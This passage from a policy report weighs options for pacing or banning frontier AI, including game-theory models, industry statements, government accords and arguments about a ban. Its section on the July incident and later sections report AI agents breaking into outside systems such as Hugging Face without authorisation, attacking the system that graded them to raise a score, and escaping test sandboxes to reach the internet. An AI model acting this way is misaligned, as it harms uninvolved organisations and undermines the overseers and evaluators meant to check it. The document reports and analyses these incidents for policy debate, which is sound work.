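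The proposal has an advantage over sanctions because it reduces the expected gain from cheating. A state has less reason to spend billions on a project that its rivals will probably wreck. It also requires little trust, and large data centres are hard to hide or defend.

Its weakness is that rivals must at least roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. An ordinary commercial training run and a bid for superintelligence may look the same from outside. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate test for a rare event, only 30 percent of alarms were real. That may justify an inspection, but an attack on the same evidence would usually be a mistake. The accused state might also be unable to prove its innocence without revealing military or commercial secrets.

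Even an attack on the right target could escalate. The target state might not know whether a cyberattack on a power station was meant to stop one training run or to prepare for war, and it might retaliate against the attacker's own data centres. If both states had nuclear weapons, the conflict could become nuclear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states should explain their escalation steps in advance and build data centres away from cities. Those precautions would reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but a leader who felt cornered might still retaliate.

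The threat could also undermine verification. Inspectors want states to gather their chips in a few known places, but an attacker could use a register of those places to choose targets. A state that feared attack would therefore have reason to keep some chips off the register. The treaty should forbid attacks on registered sites as long as inspectors have full access and can switch off the chips.

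## Getting companies and governments to agree

Inspections and penalties can enforce a limit only after governments have accepted one. By early December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies had said publicly that development should slow down, and two of the companies had delayed some training, although no treaty or law required them to.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals, and still faces the danger from the models those rivals build. A country that does the same also risks falling behind militarily. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

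A simple game shows how the pressure works. Suppose a company scores the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better for the company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each side gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. If both reason this way, both race and get 1 each, although they would prefer 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than one point for racing solves it, but a promise doesn't, because each side gains by breaking it.

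A company that fears losing control of its own AI may care less about winning. Suppose it values racing while its rival slows down at only 2 points, and both slowing down at 3. It then prefers to slow down as long as the rival does too. If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the company does better by slowing down when p is above one half. With four rivals who must all slow down, each has to be at least 84 percent likely to do so (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). This version needs no penalty, but each company needs good evidence that the others will slow down.

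People inside the companies disagree about which game they are playing. Leo Gao of OpenAI said, in a comment on the employees' statement, that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which fits either version. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge would help only in the second version, and Yudkowsky thought the purpose of a fire alarm was to create it.

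### From the pause letter to the employees' statement

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

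The letter did help make the subject respectable. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

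Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models provide a lot of useful evidence about what goes wrong.

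This point is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for governance. The employees' statement says the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately. Some of those tools, such as tamper-resistant chips that can report their own activity, take years to build. If governments had started in 2023, they might have them by now.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement's two conditions address a weakness of the 2023 letter, whose six-month pause could have expired with nothing solved. But the statement named no body to judge whether scientists agree,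 and no way to measure public support.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable option to slow down AI development. This doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down, and verification would require other companies to accept checks.

In their statement, published on 28 July, the employees similarly ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they are not asking anyone to pause or slow down now. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published and later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

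The calls became more modest as AI became more capable. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop immediately, whereas the 2026 statement asked a government to help make stopping possible. The more modest request won the support of the people who run the companies, few of whom had supported the earlier letter.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Also in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Amodei writes that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that the swarm tried to break into the system grading its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

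Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. The behaviour was not unique to OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

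### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the July incident. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
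2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step was a binding commitment, and only Anthropic made it, voluntarily. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under the plan, companies would take the time they needed to align and safeguard each model, and evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan therefore has no threshold at which work must stop.

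Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Musk, whose company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. He had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls to slow down. Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

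Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI made its first agreements with evaluators in November. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the plan in their posts but did not commit their companies to any part of it.

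Critics doubted the motives behind the proposal. David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the proposal was either an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

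A company in the lead benefits from a rule that keeps competitors in their current order, but it also has the most revenue to lose from a delay, so its lead alone doesn't reveal its motives. Whether it accepts a loss before its rivals do is better evidence.

### What actually slowed down

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive decision and said it was not prompted by a security incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei described even a six-week delay as "very substantial" (quoted by Constantin, 2026, in *Anthropic's next model slips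 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A fixed wait slows fast development more than slow development. If a new generation takes 20 weeks, a 14-day wait adds 10 percent. If it takes four weeks, the pace that OpenAI's Critical threshold implies, the same wait adds 50 percent. Even if development took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The rule also needs to define a model that advances the frontier, or a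 company could release a series of small improvements and never trigger the wait.

These delays are real sacrifices, so they partly meet Sacks's challenge. But each company chose how long to delay and can end its delay at any time.

### Whether the incident worked as a fire alarm

In this report's terms, the July incident was a warning shot rather than a fire alarm, because nobody had agreed beforehand that such an event would mean it was time to stop. OpenAI did have a published threshold for cyberattack skill that would trigger a halt, but experts disagreed about whether the incident had crossed it.

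The incident did change minds, though how much of the change it caused is uncertain. The employees' statement came out in the same month but is about automated research and does not mention the incident. Amodei cites the incident, but he published his essay seven weeks after that statement and only after METR had investigated what happened. In the days before his essay, an Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity. Berkowitz suggests that, with congressional elections less than two months away, the companies may also have acted to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

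The response on 12 September closely resembles the Brown University experiment, in which most participants walked out if their companion did. Three rivals who had been reluctant to go first spoke up within hours of Amodei. This supports Grace's view that worry builds as people watch one another. It also shows the limits of a warning shot, since most of them agreed there was a danger but carried on. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June had much less agreement behind it, but it took effect in three days because a government department had the power to issue it.

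### Where governments stand

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and how well they are aligned
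- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does give official support to the idea of outside evaluators, and it commits companies such as Meta that had promised less, but it sets no threshold and requires no halt.

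On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This makes a ban harder to draft. Nobody has yet built superintelligence in the ordinary sense, but in American government documents the word now covers every chatbot. Any official text that prohibits superintelligence will need its own definition.

Six days before the accord, Senator Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the new session, as Parekh notes, but Trump can still veto any bill they pass.

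In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) offers Congress a milder proposal, a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

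Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the parts of Amodei's essay on state law and liability. He objects to the premise, which Amodei asserts without argument, that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on that premise. If it is wrong, a law that slows development without stopping it only postpones the danger.

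The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it is closer to a fire alarm than anything in Amodei's first essay. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as long as the proposal lacks numbers, because an evolving limit can always be raised when a company gets close to it.

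Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" throughout. The next exchange was due by November.

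Before the summit, US and Chinese economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Neither government agreed to limit anything, but the incident reporting channel is the kind of hotline that Anthropic had asked about in its May research agenda.

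On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over an agreement among allies because it includes both the United States and China. But its declarations are not legally binding, and the announced subjects do not include a limit on development. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so the compact may delay the one measure that Britain could adopt by itself.

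| Measure | Kind | Whom it binds | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter, the 2025 Statement and the employees' statement | Public calls | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Company promises | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing by itself |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Company promise | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Six companies, "morally" | Nothing |
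| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement between governments | The two governments | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed agreement | Nobody yet | No halt proposed |
| Sanders bill | Proposed law | Nobody unless it passes | Superintelligence, permanently |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act (from January 2027) and the EU's AI Act | Binding law | Developers that meet the legal criteria | No development at a set level of capability |

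The binding measures are about disclosure and risk management, and the only one that would prohibit superintelligence is a bill.

### A coalition of democracies first

Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries. They share legal systems and allies, and the most capable models come from American companies, so a small group could quickly slow frontier AI development. He accepts that China's progress limits how much they can slow down, and writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

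The coalition's lead sets a rough limit on how long it can slow down before a rival catches up. If the coalition is L months ahead and works at a fraction r of its normal pace, while its rival works at a fraction c, the lead lasts L ÷ (c − r) months. With the average lead of seven months that Finke cites, a rival at full speed would catch up in 14 months if the coalition worked at half speed, and in seven if it stopped completely.

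Chinese companies might also slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with American regulation and expanding it into an international agreement later, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. If that cut China's pace to three-quarters of normal, the coalition's 14 months would become 28. The three-quarters figure is only an assumption, but the time available depends heavily on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

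The main objection to a coalition against China is that it gives China a reason to race. In June, Amodei published an essay that framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies behind export controls, and The Decoder described it as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Chip controls lengthen the lead over China and give Washington something to offer in a later deal, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that the purpose of slowing down is safety. A coalition that wanted China to join eventually would have to publish the terms of entry at the start, including which controls it would lift in return.

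### A US–China deal first

The two countries have most of the world's computing power for AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of the problem, and the dialogue gives them a place to negotiate. IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to develop ways to verify compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same tasks.

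ABC News reports that Amodei has ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on self-improvement. He compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage.

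That argument works only if both sides slow down together. With nuclear missiles, each side could check on the other by counting silos from space, but nobody can count research advances that way. A speed limit would need inspectors inside the companies, and governments that have only just agreed to exchange information are a long way from allowing that.

The United States also cannot credibly promise China that American companies will slow down while the American accord binds them only morally. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could sign an executive agreement much faster, but the next president could abandon it. Congress therefore has to pass some law before a serious deal or alongside it. Other countries would object too, because a deal between two governments could set the limits for everyone and keep the two leaders ahead.

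### A rapid agreement in a crisis

Governments sometimes agree quickly when they are frightened. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962. They agreed on a hotline the following June and on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July, after final talks that lasted less than two weeks. At the present speed of AI research, a quick agreement prompted by a scare looks more promising than a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

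However, the crisis has to be bad enough to frighten governments and mild enough to leave them able to respond. The July incident was mild, and it produced an accord that set no limits. A much worse incident might involve a model that had already spread, and an agreement on training could not recall it. Governments might also blame each other. If AI agents disabled power stations in several countries, officials would first have to establish that this was an accident and not an attack, and they might stop talking when they most needed to agree.

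The 1963 test ban also took longer to negotiate than it seems. After five years of talks, the governments knew one another's positions on inspection, so in July they could drop the part they had never settled and agree on the rest. AI negotiators have no shared draft to work from. The United States and China could use their dialogue to write one now, covering which training runs would stop, who could check, and when the halt would end unless both sides renewed it. Neither government would have to sign until it was alarmed enough to want to.

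## Weighing the case for and against a ban

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for a crisis or an alarm. Andrea Miotti, who heads the nonprofit ControlAI, made the case in June (Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). It overlaps heavily with MIRI's argument, and together they amount to this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, which would act on its own and could overpower any government.
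2. Nobody knows how to make such a system do what people intend, and research on control is falling behind capabilities.
3. If anyone builds it before solving that problem, it will probably kill everyone. One careful company or country can't prevent this, because another can go ahead.
4. Governments can still detect and stop the work, since it needs scarce chips and large data centres, but better algorithms and hardware will take that ability away.
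5. A ban would cost less than the catastrophe it makes less likely.

Governments should therefore agree now to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, and enforce the prohibition.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the second premise has support inside the companies. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki, who believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Miotti also cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models.

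Neither statement implies that the problem can't be solved. Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely, and that the chance of disaster depends on how they build it rather than being fixed. MIRI thinks nobody is anywhere near being able to build it safely. That disagreement separates most supporters of pacing from supporters of a ban. Miotti says little about the fifth premise, which is the target of several objections below.

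### Too remote or too vague to ban

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic of the first premise. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview with Forlini (2026), he called the recent incidents "totally preventable". He said OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked, but the sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing software, "were leaky and horribly designed".

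In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued against slowing down AI development. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He said it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He also expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so he thinks no superhuman system could appear suddenly.

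Leaky sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A system that breaks into strangers' computers to raise its score is an example of what campaigners for a ban fear, even if LeCun is right that the agents were doing what they had been told.

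LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, also matter because AI research mostly needs those skills. A model could understand the physical world poorly and still help to build a much better successor. If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, people would have time to respond to an alarm. His view is therefore a much stronger argument against an immediate ban than against preparing for a later one.

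Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and machine learning researcher, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", and he thinks such talk does harm when it dominates public debate. A treaty can avoid the term's vagueness by limiting something measurable, such as training compute, but it will then also prohibit some harmless models. If superintelligence is impossible, the ban will block those models without any benefit.

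### Whether rivals would cheat

August (2026) argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that a pause will most likely never come, because no company or country can risk stopping first. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A treaty is safer if governments don't want to cheat, even where inspectors could catch most cheating.

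In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MIRI argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to reject a ban. It points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't seek their own destruction. It concedes that a government might gamble if it believed AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

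A small game shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose a government values winning the race alone at 10, a mutual halt at 6 and catastrophe at −100, and let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. If the rival halts, racing is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

Halting is worth 6, so racing pays only if p is below 4 ÷ 110, or about 3.6 percent.

The game needs two more values to cover a rival that races. Say that losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0, and that if both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. Assume for now that p is the same whether one side races or both do.

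| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 8.9 | −1 | 3.95 |
| 5% | 6 | 4.5 | −5 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 6 | −1 | −10 | −5.5 |
| 50% | 6 | −45 | −50 | −47.5 |

If both governments put the risk from AI at 1 percent, each does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If both put it at 5 percent or more, each does best by copying the other, so a mutual halt can hold without a penalty. Two governments with identical interests could therefore need quite different treaties, depending only on how dangerous they think AI is. If one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 10, the first will cheat even if the second complies, unless it expects a penalty worth more than 2.9 points.

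A stronger belief in the danger can also make up for a lack of trust. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent should halt only if it thinks its rival is at least 76 percent likely to do the same. If it puts the risk at 10 percent, that threshold falls to 39 percent.

None of this justifies halting alone. If the rival races, racing beats halting in every row of the table, even at a 50 percent risk, because the rival can cause the catastrophe by itself. Halting alone is the better choice only if it makes catastrophe sufficiently less likely. For example, if the risk is 10 percent when only the rival races, it would have to exceed 14.3 percent when both race. The difference could be that large if competition makes both sides careless, or if the side that stops was far ahead.

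The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If winning alone is worth 20, racing against a halted rival is worthwhile up to a risk of 11.7 percent, so MIRI's 95-to-5 gamble looks attractive. A more awkward problem is that p can differ between developers. A government might believe that its own careful companies run a 2 percent risk and its rival's reckless ones 10 percent. It would then race even if the rival halted, and if both governments thought this way, neither would stop. Amodei may be right that care can make the risk very small, but every competitor would like to believe this about itself.

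The game also includes only the two players. People in other countries would share the catastrophe but have little claim on the prize, so a race can be wrong even when it benefits both racers.

Miotti and MIRI both find the history of nuclear weapons encouraging. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945. But the number of states that own them has grown from one to nine over the same period. If a single superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a ban that limited ownership no better than this would eventually fail. It might still delay superintelligence for a long time, and MIRI suggests that eighty years could well be enough.

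MIRI cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the country most able to break an AI ban has them. China or the United States would comply with a ban only if its government believed that it would otherwise be racing towards disaster.

### Lives and growth lost to delay

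Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A delay in developing AI could kill people in his father's position, just as an AI accident could.

As a rough calculation, suppose more advanced AI would prevent a third of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean about 20 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, a one-year delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.24 percentage points (20 million ÷ 8.2 billion). A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than about 2.4 points, and the eighty-year delay MIRI mentions by more than about 20.

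The comparison favours a short delay even for someone who thinks the danger is small. A ban lasting generations makes sense only if the danger is large and the ban removes most of it. People who also count the lives of future generations will accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while those who expect AI to end nearly all disease will accept a shorter one.

The estimate probably overstates the loss to medicine in one respect. Under most drafts, researchers could keep using existing models and build specialised medical systems. Medicine would lose only the extra progress that more capable general models would bring, and nobody knows how large that is.

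Economic growth raises a similar question, but a society can later recover much of its lost income, unlike lost lives. The political difficulty is that some of the economic loss would be immediate. Investors have valued AI companies on the expectation that models will improve, and a ban would undermine it on the day governments announced it.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

To enforce a ban, someone must be able to find forbidden work and stop it. Mowshowitz supports building the ability to slow down, but concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that doing so necessarily gives some group of people a way to steer part of humanity's future, and that there are reasons to worry about this.

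Opponents sometimes go further and predict a totalitarian world government. In a discussion under the post *AI pause will likely backfire*, one commenter objects that this ignores the options in between. The commenter suggests that national governments could start by monitoring computing power and making clear that existing laws apply to AI, while committing to build an international system later. The same commenter considers a global pause highly unlikely, so the reply is more a defense of regulation than of a ban.

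Supporters of a ban have two better answers. First, hardly anyone owns enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, so inspectors could leave almost everybody alone. Second, the AI race also concentrates power. If superintelligence is controllable, whoever controls the first one could dominate everyone else, with no treaty to restrain them.

Those answers are convincing while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. They get weaker each year because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, so enforcers have to watch smaller clusters and eventually individual researchers. The loss of liberty under a ban would therefore grow with time, even if the text of the treaty never changed. A government that accepts a five-year ban should consider separately whether it would accept the surveillance a fifty-year ban would need.

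### Progress stored up during a halt

If a halt covers only training, new chips and better algorithms continue to accumulate. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and the chips available to a leading developer double each year, its first run after a two-year halt could have 144 times the effective compute of its last run before the halt (6² × 2²), and people would have had no experience with the models in between.

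The developer would still be no more advanced than if it had never stopped, and probably less so, since researchers need large runs to find out which ideas work. But society would lose the gradual approach, which gives people a chance to notice problems while they are small. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would restore some of it. If each step tripled the effective compute, the developer would need five steps to use up the 144-fold gain, with tests after each one.

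That remedy works only if the limit stays in force through the restart, when companies will press hardest to abandon it. The stored-up chips and ideas also make cheating more rewarding during the halt.

Restricting chip production and capabilities research would reduce the buildup of chips and research advances during a ban. The objection about this buildup is therefore strong against a pause in training alone and fairly weak against a broader ban. But a broader ban needs more surveillance, so its supporters can't fully answer both the objection about buildup and the one about surveillance.

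### Protecting today's leaders

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. A company that is behind, or the Chinese government, would see preserving those advantages as a reason to refuse. In his second essay, Amodei also argues that Anthropic influences other companies' safety practices most when it leads, so he sees its advantage as part of the safety plan.

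Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on where governments set it. If they set it at the level of the best existing model, the leader has to stop there while everyone else can catch up.

A limit below the best existing models, such as the one MIRI proposes, would by contrast preserve the leaders' advantage until their models became obsolete, which might take a long time if nobody could train better ones.

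Governments could require the leading companies to sell access to everyone on equal terms, or to retire their models above the limit. Requiring equal access would leave a few companies in charge of an essential service, much like a regulated electricity network, while retiring the models would take useful products away from customers. A campaign for the lower limit needs to choose one of these options, because otherwise it is asking those who are behind to stay behind permanently.

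### How people would use the time

Amodei still thinks nobody could have made good use of a pause in 2023, but he now sees a use for extra time. He has also become more hopeful about getting it. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei said in January 2026 that AI posed an existential risk but that slowing it was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on.

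By September Amodei was calling current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wants the time for public debate on how to use AI.

Amodei has changed his mind for a reason that other people can check. Developers now have models that deceive, cheat and attack computers, so they can test whether a proposed remedy works. But if researchers can learn things from each generation of models that they couldn't learn from the last, studying today's models will become less useful after a while, and somebody will say that learning more requires a more capable one. His argument therefore supports a pause of a year or two much better than one of several decades.

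MIRI's supporters can reply that researchers learned little from the years already spent racing, and that researchers without a solution should not demand more dangerous systems to study. That is a good argument against resuming too soon, but the time gained might still produce nothing. A company under a halt has fewer rivals to fear and may simply cut costs. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring companies to devote a share of their computing power to safety research and to publish the results. August's objection would still apply to getting such a treaty signed, but the requirement would at least be an answer to the question Amodei asked about 2023.

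### What researchers and the public want

Opinion surveys give some evidence of whether the public would accept a ban, though not of how dangerous AI is. Small differences in how the questions are worded can change the results a good deal.

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about the scientific advances it may bring.

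People respond more harshly to questions about superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute poll of American adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, but later polls had similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports the highest figure, but the bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, and some of its supporters may want only one.

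These results are compatible if people distinguish AI in general from superintelligence. The public would then support pacing AI in general and banning superintelligence, which is roughly what some of the treaty drafts would do.

Polls on the danger itself need more careful interpretation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But a person can reasonably be "concerned" about a risk of 1 percent, and in the game above that person would still race. A Quinnipiac computer scientist who commented on the results said Americans worry much more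 about people using AI to harm others, a danger that a ban on superintelligence would only partly address.

Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That phrase covers both Amodei's position and Miotti's, so the figure doesn't measure support for a ban. Foreign policy experts are more divided. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them about the world in 2035, they disagreed on almost everything except that governments are failing to keep pace with AI (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

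All the public polls are of Americans. A treaty would also need the agreement of the Chinese leadership, whose private estimate of the risk matters more to the outcome than any of these poll results.

### Acting now or waiting for the alarm

Miotti wants governments to act before another warning shot. Waiting for an alarm is attractive because it would impose few burdens unless the alarm sounded, whereas a ban would impose them immediately. Whether waiting is better than a ban depends on how often the alarm would fail.

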